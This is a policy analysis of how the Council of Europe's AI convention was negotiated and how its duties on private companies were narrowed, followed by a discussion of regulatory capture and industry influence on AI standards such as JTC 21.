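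Of the 31 civil society groups, academic bodies and other private organisations listed under another heading, 20 had at least one representative. Two of the 20 belong on the business side. They are ICC and Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks. The other 18 registered 34 people, about seven times as many as the partners did. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group, and the International Council on Environmental Economics and Development registered six each. Governments had far more staff available than most of these groups, and the United Kingdom alone registered 14.

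By these numbers, civil society had a much larger presence than business at the end of the negotiations, but not necessarily more influence. An attendance list does not record who spoke, who proposed wording or which governments took it up. ETNO and ICC each speak for many companies, so one delegate can present the position of dozens of firms that did not attend. Companies can also send written comments or lobby national ministries, and neither would appear in the list. Google's absence may mean that it had lost interest, relied on an association or was content with the draft. A civil society group with six delegates may also achieve less than one with a single well-prepared lawyer. The list covers only CAI's tenth plenary, in March 2024, by which time delegations had been discussing drafts for well over a year.

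Affiliations can mislead as well, because people change roles. The person who represented Holistic AI in March 2024 was part of Türkiye's delegation by November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's list for CAI's last plenary. At both meetings, the non-profit ALLAI had a former human rights director of the Council of Europe on its team. Someone who knows the organisation and its delegates that well may have more influence than several newcomers.

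Partner companies seem to have been more closely involved in drafting in some of the smaller groups that wrote non-binding standards. In 2018 and 2019, a committee of experts worked on the human rights aspects of automated data processing. Google attended its first two meetings, and Microsoft attended its second and third. According to the 2022 overview, partners regularly took part and commented on the committee's documents. In April 2021, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and IEEE attended a meeting that reviewed the second draft of the guidelines on partnerships between schools and private firms. A company's comments are likely to have more influence in such a meeting than in a plenary of more than forty governments.

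### How companies take part now

CDNET's mandate gives partners no seat of their own, but the Council of Europe still promotes committee work to them. Its current partnership page lists participation in committees as a form of cooperation, for the development of "legally and politically binding standards". The scheme's other page goes further, saying companies can "influence the development of Council of Europe policies for the internet". These statements may be accurate, since other committees may still admit partners. However, a company that signed a letter today in the hope of joining the main committee on AI would still have to apply under a heading meant for civil society.

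The Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026), a news report on the committee's first plenary, mentions states, civil society observers and invited experts, but no companies. The three partners that did attend had got their places in different ways. According to the draft meeting report, CDNET had admitted 24 former CAI observers by written procedure. The attendance list has 24 names under civil society, including IEEE and ICC, so these two presumably got their places this way. ICC had already sat with civil society in CAI, whereas IEEE had sat with the partner companies.

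The Internet Society had also been on CAI's list of partners, but it had to apply again. It was one of twelve applicants that the plenary invited for an exchange before the committee decided on their requests. The secretariat reminded delegations that each member state had one vote, in an e-mail that the Council of Europe (2026) published with one of the applications. On 4 May, Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank that was also among the twelve, announced that it had become an observer and was joining 34 civil society organisations, including the Internet Society. Since 24 organisations had places previously, the committee must have accepted most of the applicants.

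A company without such an association behind it has fewer options. It could apply as an "interested organisation", and at least one applicant in April, HUX AI, sent its founder and chief executive. But a firm the size of Google could hardly present itself as civil society. The committee can invite company staff to a hearing as experts, and a government can put them in its delegation. In March 2024, one of Italy's two representatives in CAI was the chief executive of a state-owned telecoms infrastructure company. Microsoft's new framework agreement might open another channel. Any sign of that could first show up in the participants' list for CDNET's second plenary, which the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* schedules for 21 to 23 October 2026.

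The new mandate makes business influence harder to follow. CAI's lists had a heading for partner companies, so readers could easily see which of them had come. The CDNET list places ICC between the digital rights group Homo Digitalis and a council on environmental economics, and doesn't identify ICC as a business representative.

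## The Council of Europe's AI convention: who drafted it and how duties on companies were narrowed

Partner companies were observers in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) throughout the negotiation of the AI convention, but governments settled the most disputed wording in a drafting group where no company had its own seat. Governments also excluded campaign groups and the Council of Europe's parliamentarians from that group. At the very end, the group agreed on a clause that lets each state choose how far the treaty's duties extend to private companies. The negotiation is therefore a good test of whether the partnership, company lobbying elsewhere or the governments themselves narrowed those duties.

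### How governments closed the drafting group

At CAI's second meeting, in September 2022, the United States proposed a drafting group limited to potential parties to the treaty, meaning the European Union and the states that might later join. Canada and the United Kingdom supported the proposal. According to ICC, which attended as an observer, the committee did not formally approve it by consensus, but the minutes presented it as approved. Delegations therefore argued about it again in January 2023. Observers asked them to draw on the expertise of civil society and business, and several governments, including Slovenia and Austria, made similar comments. A reversal seemed possible until the United Kingdom and the EU suggested upholding the decision, and the other countries all agreed.

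The rule let the United States and Canada help write the treaty as potential parties, although they are not members of the Council of Europe and had no vote in CAI. It gave no place in the drafting group to the Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, even though the organisation needs the Assembly's opinion before it adopts a treaty. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Assembly's report on the treaty, the Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024) recalls attending several plenaries on the Assembly's behalf. She could speak and propose wording there, but she could not attend the drafting sessions that came before each plenary.

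The rule excluding stakeholders from the drafting also applied to companies. ICC describes the exclusion as covering all stakeholders, and it would have had good reason to tell its members about any exemption for companies. It also reports that Meta and Microsoft, two of the largest partners, attended the January plenary, which confirmed that they would not take part in the drafting.

ICC does not report the reasons the United States gave. Governments often find it easier to make concessions in private, and a closed group protects them from industry lobbyists as much as from campaigners. But exclusion can hurt a small non-profit more than a large company, because the company can lobby ministries in several capitals, while the non-profit may depend on the committee for most of its contact with delegates.

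Civil society groups objected at once. In a statement of 17 January 2023, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Center for AI and Digital Policy said it had contributed to the Council of Europe's work on AI for more than two years and was concerned about the decision. Civil society organisations also wrote to the secretariat asking at least to observe the drafting sessions, but the sessions stayed closed. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts, describes them as confidential. In June 2023, CAI told the secretariat to organise further informal meetings of the group until December to look for solutions to the issues still in dispute.

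### What observers could still do

Observers could still influence the text in writing and orally. The drafting group was to work on one or more sections at a time. Observers would receive the result before the next plenary and could respond in writing. According to ICC, the plenary would then spend a substantial part of its time on their comments. Ævarsdóttir confirms that observers could submit drafting proposals and explain them orally.

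These comments may have had some effect. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which took part as an observer, said at the end of the last plenary that it had met obstacles but also "commendable goodwill". It welcomed a clause giving people a way to lodge a complaint. In the December 2023 draft, that clause was still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The final treaty includes the clause, but nobody outside the drafting group can say whose arguments kept it in.

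This procedure needs enough time between drafting and decision, and there was hardly any for the clause on private companies. Ævarsdóttir writes that the drafting group settled the compromise at the very last stages and that the plenary received it with "no time for meaningful analysis and debate". By then, an observer who disliked the wording would have had to persuade a government to reopen a compromise with dozens of others.

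The Council of Europe (2024) gives a more favourable account in the explanatory report published with the treaty, which states that 68 civil society and industry representatives were "participating in the negotiations together with States". This fairly describes the plenaries but is misleading about the drafting. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who later advised the non-profit ALLAI, said publicly that the process had moved away from the "envisaged multistakeholder model". Kleijssen was not neutral, as he had pushed for a stronger treaty, but his description agrees with that of ICC, whose members had quite different interests.

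### The scope clause from draft to draft

A treaty's scope clause determines whose activities it covers. CAHAI had wanted this treaty to include private actors, and the Parliamentary Assembly had taken the same position in 2020. In June 2022 the ministers' deputies told CAI to draft an instrument "of a transversal nature", meaning that it would apply across sectors.

CAI published three drafts of the convention. The committee's chair prepared the revised Zero Draft, published in February 2023, with the secretariat's help, and CAI noted that it did not reflect the final outcome of the negotiations. The next draft, from July 2023, mixed provisions that delegations had provisionally accepted with new proposals from the chair, as Digital Watch explains. Neither draft reliably shows what individual governments wanted.

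The Council of Europe (2023) published the third draft on 18 December, after the second reading, with competing versions of the scope clause. Option A applied the convention to all "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It made no distinction between public and private bodies, so a state would have had the same duties for a bank's AI system as for a ministry's.

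Option B applied the convention directly only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf. For private entities, a state would have promised to take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention". Option C opened with the same broad scope as option A, but a later chapter set different duties for public authorities and private entities. States would have had to take all appropriate measures, including legislation, to make public authorities comply, but for private entities they would only have had to "take steps to address progressively risks and impacts". Because of the word "progressively", a state could have delayed action for years without clearly breaching that duty.

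All three options therefore required states to do something about private companies. The dispute was over how much, how soon, and by what means.

Shortly before the last plenary, in March 2024, delegations received a version with added options that let a state opt out of covering private entities. Under one proposal, the treaty would have applied fully to companies unless a state declared otherwise. A state could have done so only under strict conditions and would still have had to address the risks. Ævarsdóttir preferred option A but considered this proposal acceptable because full coverage would have remained the default. The drafting group then replaced the opt-out with a choice.

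| Version | Public authorities and those acting for them | Other private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, December 2023 | Full application | Full application |
| Option B, December 2023 | Full application | "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
| Option C, December 2023 | "all appropriate measures, including legislation" | "steps to address progressively risks and impacts" |
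| Conditional opt-out, March 2024 | Full application | Full application unless a state opts out; steps against risks in any case |
| Final text, May 2024 | "shall apply this Convention" | "shall address risks and impacts", by applying the treaty's main chapters or "taking other appropriate measures" |

### What Article 3 requires

The scope clause is now Article 3 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) published as number 225 in its treaty series. Under paragraph 1(a), each party must apply the convention to the activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. Under paragraph 1(b), it must address the risks and impacts of other private activities "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking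 other appropriate measures.

Those chapters contain nearly all of the treaty's substance, covering human rights and democracy, principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, remedies, risk management, and implementation. If a town council uses software to rank applicants for social housing, the treaty applies in full, even if a company runs the software under contract. If a bank uses similar software to assess borrowers, what the treaty requires depends on the state's declaration. A state that applies the chapters in full must have measures to ensure that, where the system could significantly affect human rights, affected people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. It must also require risk management, including testing before first use "where appropriate". A state that chooses other measures must address the risks of the bank's software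 but does not have to do so in any of these ways.

According to the explanatory report, the duty in paragraph 1(b) is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and such a state may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". The report's general list of ways to carry out the treaty also includes industry agreements that support self-regulation. A government could therefore present a voluntary agreement with technology companies as part of its compliance with the convention. This may be the clause's most valuable feature for companies that prefer non-binding commitments to legislation.

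A government that relied only on voluntary pledges could still face questions. Article 24 requires each party to report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private activities. The Conference of the Parties, where the treaty's members will meet, can make non-binding recommendations. Ævarsdóttir regards the reporting duty as compensation for the weaker scope clause and hopes pressure from other governments will gradually improve coverage.

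Parties can also amend their declarations at any time. According to the explanatory report, the drafters expect the approach of states that decline full application "to develop over time", which suggests movement towards stricter rules. But the clause does not prevent a state that has chosen full application from switching to other measures, and a company facing expensive new duties at home would have reason to ask for such a switch.

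The change of scope weakened the treaty less than it might seem, because even option A would have bound companies only indirectly, through duties on states. The treaty requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government with suitable laws may not need new ones. European governments must also protect people from abuses by private actors under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 of the AI treaty forbids them to use the flexible clause to limit their existing human rights obligations. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract wording does not make its obligations weak, since human rights law can give them content. But she concludes from the drafts that the level of protection fell, partly because the drafters chose to regulate private actors only indirectly. The fall matters more in countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan, where the European Court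 of Human Rights has no jurisdiction.

Other provisions that could have affected companies also changed. The December draft would have required states to protect whistleblowers and to make companies publish information, where appropriate, about how they handle risks. It also contained an article on preserving health, with the environment in brackets. The final treaty has none of these requirements, although its preamble mentions health and the environment. The draft called for states to create mechanisms for banning or suspending certain uses of AI, while the final text calls for them to "assess the need" for such steps. Most of this wording was in brackets in December, meaning governments had not yet agreed to it. A few provisions became firmer. For example, the drafters dropped the optional words "that seek" from the provision on accountability, which left a duty to take measures "to ensure"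 it.

### National security and defence

Governments also limited the treaty's effect on themselves. In September 2023, civil society groups urged them either to leave national security out of the treaty or to treat it only as a ground for lawful, necessary and proportionate restrictions. One option in the December draft came close to the second request and would have let a state restrict particular provisions where necessary to protect "essential national security interests".

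The final text broadens the national security exemption by dropping the word "essential" and the test of necessity. A state does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies whatever kind of body carries out the activity, so it can cover a company working for an intelligence service. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers the other uses of a system that also serves security purposes. The convention excludes national defence altogether, in wording taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

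### Objections and the organisation's reply

About a hundred organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) on 5 March 2024, nine days before CAI finished drafting the convention. The letter called on governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. It said that leaving out private companies, "including Big Tech", would give them a "blank check". Besides digital rights groups, the signatories included the European Broadcasting Union and EUROMIL, a federation of military associations and trade unions.

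Public bodies made similar criticisms. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, said on 11 March that limiting the treaty to the public sector would contradict the project's purpose. This was awkward for the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU and had the supervisor's staff in its delegation. Two days later, the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights said states should have a duty to protect people from violations by both public and private actors. When the last plenary ended on 14 March, the network of human rights institutions warned of "an important protection gap" and criticised the frequent use of "seek to ensure", "where appropriate" and similar phrases.

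The Parliamentary Assembly had less than a month to respond, because the ministers sent it the text on 20 March and wanted to adopt the treaty in May. It approved the draft unanimously on 18 April, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, but regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors. The draft opinion in Ævarsdóttir's report called the differentiated approach "a significant loophole" and urged all member states to choose full application when they ratified.

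Ævarsdóttir did not propose an amendment on private companies, because she thought it unrealistic to expect governments to reopen that compromise. The report instead concentrated on national security, and also proposed changes such as protection for whistleblowers and an article on health and the environment. After the vote, Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy urged the ministers to accept the Assembly's recommendations, according to the center's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The ministers adopted the convention on 17 May without any of these changes.

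The Council of Europe said in its announcement of the adoption, which CAIDP reproduces, that the two ways of covering companies were "necessary because of the differences in legal systems around the world". It wanted a treaty with members well beyond Europe, and eleven non-member states had helped to negotiate it. Ævarsdóttir partly accepts this argument. She considers the treaty's potential global reach an important achievement and understands why states with different legal traditions needed some flexibility.

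Civil society groups had already answered the argument in a letter to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State. They wrote that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself and not "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The final text partly meets this objection, because any state can choose full coverage of companies. But differences in legal systems do not explain why the drafters gave up full coverage as the default, since the conditional opt-out would also have accommodated a state with constitutional difficulties. That opt-out would have marked the state as an exception, and reluctant governments probably preferred a clause that presented both choices as equally normal.

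Five of the eleven non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed, and none has ratified. The clause may have brought in fewer countries than the organisation hoped. The signatures are some evidence that flexibility helped, but nobody can know which of the five would have refused a treaty with a conditional opt-out.

### Why the duties became narrower

Pressure through the Digital Partnership is the explanation with the least support. As observers, partners could argue for a narrower clause, and ICC told its members that it would discuss the concerns of companies following the process. But the decisive bargaining took place in a group the partners could not join, and few of them attended the plenary that received the result. If access through the partnership had been the main cause, the text should also have been weakest where that access was greatest.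 Yet companies had observer seats in the earlier committee, CAHAI, too, and it unanimously adopted recommendations that favoured covering the private sector.

The partnership may have mattered more on other points. In January 2023, CAI decided to keep HUDERIA, its method for assessing AI systems, outside the convention. ICC called this a key point of interest for industry, which feared a conflict with the EU's AI Act. Slovakia warned that requiring the method for private uses of AI would be problematic and could reduce its uptake. The decision suited business because it left HUDERIA voluntary, but ICC does not report that any company proposed it, and Slovakia may have reached its view independently. CAHAI had also suggested a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves the details to states. The advantages listed in its feasibility study included easier acceptance by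 states and avoiding rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. The study does not show that these arguments came from companies.

Lobbying of national governments is more plausible, because it did not require a seat in Strasbourg. A company could have asked officials in Washington, London or Brussels to resist option A, and those officials could then have argued against it inside the drafting group. But there is little evidence that this happened. According to Stoyanova, the public documents from CAI's ten plenaries reveal nothing about individual states' positions, apart from a compilation of comments on the Zero Draft that the campaign group Statewatch released. The open letter accuses some governments of trying to exclude large technology companies, but doesn't claim the companies asked them to. To show that lobbying changed the clause, a researcher would need something like a company's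 submission to a ministry, followed by similar wording in that ministry's instructions to its delegates.

The best direct evidence is for the explanation that governments themselves wanted narrower duties on companies. Ævarsdóttir states that some negotiating governments "were not ready to accept" equal treatment of public and private bodies, and that options B and C appeared for that reason. She does not name those governments in that passage, but the letter to Blinken shows that campaigners saw the United States as a main obstacle. The security exemption also supports this explanation. Governments had their own reasons to protect their intelligence services, and they weakened that clause in the same closed negotiations, which shows they could narrow the treaty without help from business.

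The EU's behaviour suggests that closing the drafting group and narrowing the scope were separate aims. It supported the closure in January 2023, but a year later, in a headline cited by CAIDP, the news outlet Euractiv reported that the EU was preparing to "push back" on an exemption for the private sector. By the last plenary, the European Parliament had just approved the AI Act, which regulates private companies, so a clause that let each party choose its own method would not weaken the EU's rules at home. This may have made the compromise easier to accept.

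States' own preferences are therefore the most likely immediate cause. Lobbying may still be a deeper cause, since a government's preferences may come from years of contact with its technology industry. The published documents do not show how much of the resistance to option A came from companies and how much came from constitutional law, economic policy or a general dislike of treaties that regulate business.

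### Ratifications and declarations

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The EU chose full application, committing in a declaration attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It will do so through the AI Act, and other EU laws may contribute. This commitment is stronger than "other appropriate measures", but it adds little to companies' existing duties because the EU is relying on legislation it adopted in 2024. The main practical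 change is that the EU will have to report on those rules to other governments once the treaty is in force.

Two other signatories have made declarations on private companies. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply the chapters in full, while Ukraine announced in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures. The Council of Europe justified this flexibility by differences around the world, but Ukraine is one of its members, so non-European states are not the only ones to use it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no declaration by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan, which can wait until they ratify to make one.

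Several websites wrongly report that the convention is already in force. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect that November. None of the three has ratified it, and France has not signed it. The Council of Europe's page on the treaty lists the EU as the only party. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch database still showed only one ratification in October.

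The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month following the three months after that condition is met, according to the website of the Council of Europe's Secretary General. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The Council of the European Union decided that only the EU itself should join, so under the present arrangement the three must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. The treaty had only one ratification in October 2026, so it cannot take effect before February 2027.

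The EU's member states may still join the convention later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state, and if it cannot get them, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the EU. The number of votes matters because the conference will review how each party deals with private companies and can recommend how to interpret Article 3.

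## How company involvement can weaken a standard, and the evidence that it does

The duties on companies in the AI convention became narrower during the negotiations, but the published record does not show that companies caused this. A rule can end up weak for many reasons, and an industry can benefit from a weak rule it did nothing to bring about. Social scientists have argued since at least the 1950s about how to distinguish such cases from capture, in which a regulated industry repeatedly steers rules away from the public interest and towards its own.

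### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry typically acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Established firms gain when the state keeps competitors out, and politicians supply such rules in return for votes and money. His examples included limits on the weight of trucks and licences for certain occupations. He also recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects, not its stated aims.

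Looking for firms that benefit from a rule is too weak a test for capture, because every rule helps some firms more than others. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a higher standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that others can test and reject, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

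The public interest is hard to define for an international standard. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at how statutes represent it. A committee like CAI has no statute, and its mandate had two different aims, human rights and innovation. The technical standards that support the EU's AI Act are easier to judge, because the Act sets out what they must achieve.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when an industry has made a rule less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one. So even proof that companies had weakened the AI convention would not by itself be a reason for states to reject it. Stigler mostly had in mind rules that kept rivals out, but campaigners against technology companies usually complain about loose or missing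 duties, a problem Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture".

Their standard of proof is demanding, and they accept that it may miss real cases. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline industry, the American case closest to meeting it, but even there they find proof of industry action hard to find. Such proof is even harder to find for a committee that drafts in private, so a lack of it is only weak evidence that companies had no influence.

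### Setting the agenda

A company can influence a standard before drafting starts by changing the question governments try to answer. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinationals, argues that large technology companies have framed Europe's choices as being between those two outcomes. A government that accepts this framing will tend to ask how light the duties on companies can be. According to SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. This spending shows that the rules matter to the companies, but it doesn't measure how much they changed them.

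The same thing can happen inside a committee when somebody has to supply the first draft. JTC 21 is the committee writing the AI Act's standards for CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in an interview for its report *Bias baked in* (2025), that work there often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to the company's text.

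### Supplying the information

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know little about a technology ask those who know more, and that in AI these are often dominant companies with a stake in the answer. Such a company can mislead a committee without lying, by being vague. Crawford and Sobel's model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows why a biased expert's advice tends to be vague even when the listener knows about the bias.

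Suppose a committee has to set the interval between tests of an AI system. The longest safe interval, θ, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 year, and only the firm knows it. The firm sends the committee a message that the committee cannot check, and the committee then sets an interval y. The committee's loss is (y − θ)², so it wants y to equal θ. The firm's loss is (y − θ − b)², whatever message it sends, so it wants an interval that is longer by b, its bias. The committee knows b.

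If the committee believed exact figures, the firm would report the true figure plus b. The committee would expect this and subtract b, which would give the firm a reason to add more, so exact reports are not credible. The firm can still choose credibly between a few broad statements, such as "short", "medium" and "long". Each covers a range of values, and the committee chooses the middle of that range.

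This works only if the firm has no reason to pick the wrong statement. When θ lies on the border between two ranges, the firm must be equally happy with either response, so the interval it wants, the border plus b, must be halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. If the lower range has width w and the upper one has width v, then w/2 + b = v/2 − b, so v = w + 4b, and each range is 4b wider than the one below it.

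If b = 0.05, or about 18 days, three ranges have widths of w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so w is about 0.13 and the borders are at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would have a total width of 4w + 1.2, which is more than 1, so the firm can credibly send at most three messages. It can say that the safe interval is under seven weeks, between seven weeks and five and a half months, or longer. The committee responds with an interval of about 24, 110 or 268 days, respectively.

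What the firm tells the committee is most precise when the news is bad for the firm, because a firm that wants long intervals between tests has little reason to claim that only a short one is safe. When the firm says its product needs little testing, the committee learns only that θ is in roughly the top half of the scale.

The firm conveys less as its bias grows. Two ranges have a total width of 2w + 4b, which must equal 1, so w cannot be positive once b reaches 0.25. A firm that wants the interval to be at least three months too long therefore conveys nothing, and the committee might as well choose six months without asking.

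These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody can measure a real company's bias this precisely, a real standard has many clauses, and a company that misleads a committee may lose the committee's trust. But the model still shows why independent expertise is so valuable. With no information, the committee's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The firm's three messages reduce it to about 0.016. If a public laboratory could place θ within a band 0.2 wide, the error would fall to about 0.003 without any help from the firm, and a firm with a bias of 0.05 would then have nothing credible to add.

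The result also changes when the committee can check the evidence. If a firm can prove its figure with test data, and the committee treats a refusal to do so as a bad sign, firms with good results will publish them, and the committee can infer that the firms that stay silent have worse ones. The Council of Europe's letters do not require evidence that can be checked.

### Numbers, shared outlook and money

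A company can also make its view look more widely held than it is. CEN and CENELEC consist of national standards bodies, whose delegations vote on drafts, and a company can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants can make a company's influence harder to detect, since they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. A company would find it harder to exaggerate support for its view in the Council of Europe's committees, where each delegation answers to a government and partner companies have mostly sent one or two people, if any.

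People who work together for years may also start to see problems in the same way. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the industry's new regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter shows only what one interested person expected, though writers have often quoted it as proof of capture.

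In AI, standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC used a definition of risk that, according to an expert active in both their AI committee and JTC 21, would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. The expert said nobody had challenged the definition at the international level until it came up in JTC 21. Companies may have promoted it because it suited them, or the engineers and managers involved may just have been used to thinking about risks to an organisation. Only the first would be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

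Money affects who can attend, since experts in standards committees typically pay their own travel and hotel costs. Companies can also use it to win goodwill by hosting or sponsoring meetings. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a plenary of JTC 21 in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. There is no evidence that either event changed a clause, and the cost of taking part probably matters more. According to figures in the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, its grants to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in European standard-setting total about €4.2 million a year for all subjects, not just AI.

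### Choosing a friendlier forum

A company that expects to lose in one committee can try to move the decision to another. European standards bodies give priority to international standards that meet European requirements, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. The group's sources said large technology companies were even more dominant in the international AI committee than in its European counterpart, JTC 21. The international committee also tended to write recommendations where the AI Act needs requirements, and the consumer and union groups with a place in JTC 21 have no automatic right to join it. A company can therefore get a text agreed internationally and then present it in Europe as an existing consensus.

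Governments choose forums too. The Commission left a third European standards organisation, ETSI, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

### What the evidence shows

Evidence about companies can show that they were present, that they changed a text, or that the change harmed the public. Most of the available evidence shows only that they were present.

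In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about industry influence. The experts described agenda-setting by the industry (15 experts), advocacy aimed at legislators (13), steering of academic research (10), management of information (9) and a form of cultural capture in which companies benefit from their status (7). They mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily.

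These figures count experts who mentioned a mechanism, not cases in which it worked. The study also covers only one country's policy as of 2024. It is useful for deciding where to investigate, but it cannot show that any particular rule changed.

The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), says the paper offers a framework for identifying how the AI industry influences regulation and the public narrative around it, and sorts the most common mechanisms into categories. These categories make cases easier to compare, but someone still has to trace each change in a text back to a company.

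The most detailed evidence of company presence is Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21's members. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, so the group searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members. It also examined three national committees that feed into JTC 21 and publish lists of their participants.

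| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies (55% together) | 23, including think tanks (16%) | 13 (9%) |
| France | No total given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About one in five | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 | No figure | No figure |

The count has weaknesses, some of which the group acknowledges. The Commission put the committee's membership at more than 200, so the search missed many people. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership, which could have inflated their share. The 55% also includes many people from outside the largest technology companies. More than half of the company representatives were from European firms, in fields including medical devices and telecoms. The group identified at least 15 current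 employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei, about a tenth of the total.

However, a task group within JTC 21 sent out a questionnaire on the committee's diversity in March 2025, and according to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Yet in January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had acknowledged in its answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

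The two results may be closer than they look. An independent consultant could count as industry in one and as independent in the other, and members from outside industry may have been keener to answer a questionnaire about diversity. Outsiders cannot check this because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In November 2026 she found no maladministration but asked the Commission to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

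Even a perfect headcount would be a poor guide to who writes the text. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing. If those five come from large companies, industry has more influence than its 55% share suggests. But a few well-prepared consumer advocates could also have more influence than their numbers suggest, and civil society members of JTC 21 told the Observatory that they were making a difference.

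Showing influence requires comparing what companies asked for with how the text changed. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee made this comparison for US federal agencies, using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 public comments. They found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters, but not other groups. This is better evidence of influence than an attendance list, but it concerns national agencies, whose procedures differ from those of an international committee. Repeating the comparison for CAI's drafting group would require access to its proposals.

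The closest thing to such a comparison for AI standards is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert active in both committees, large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it as the AI Act's standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required.

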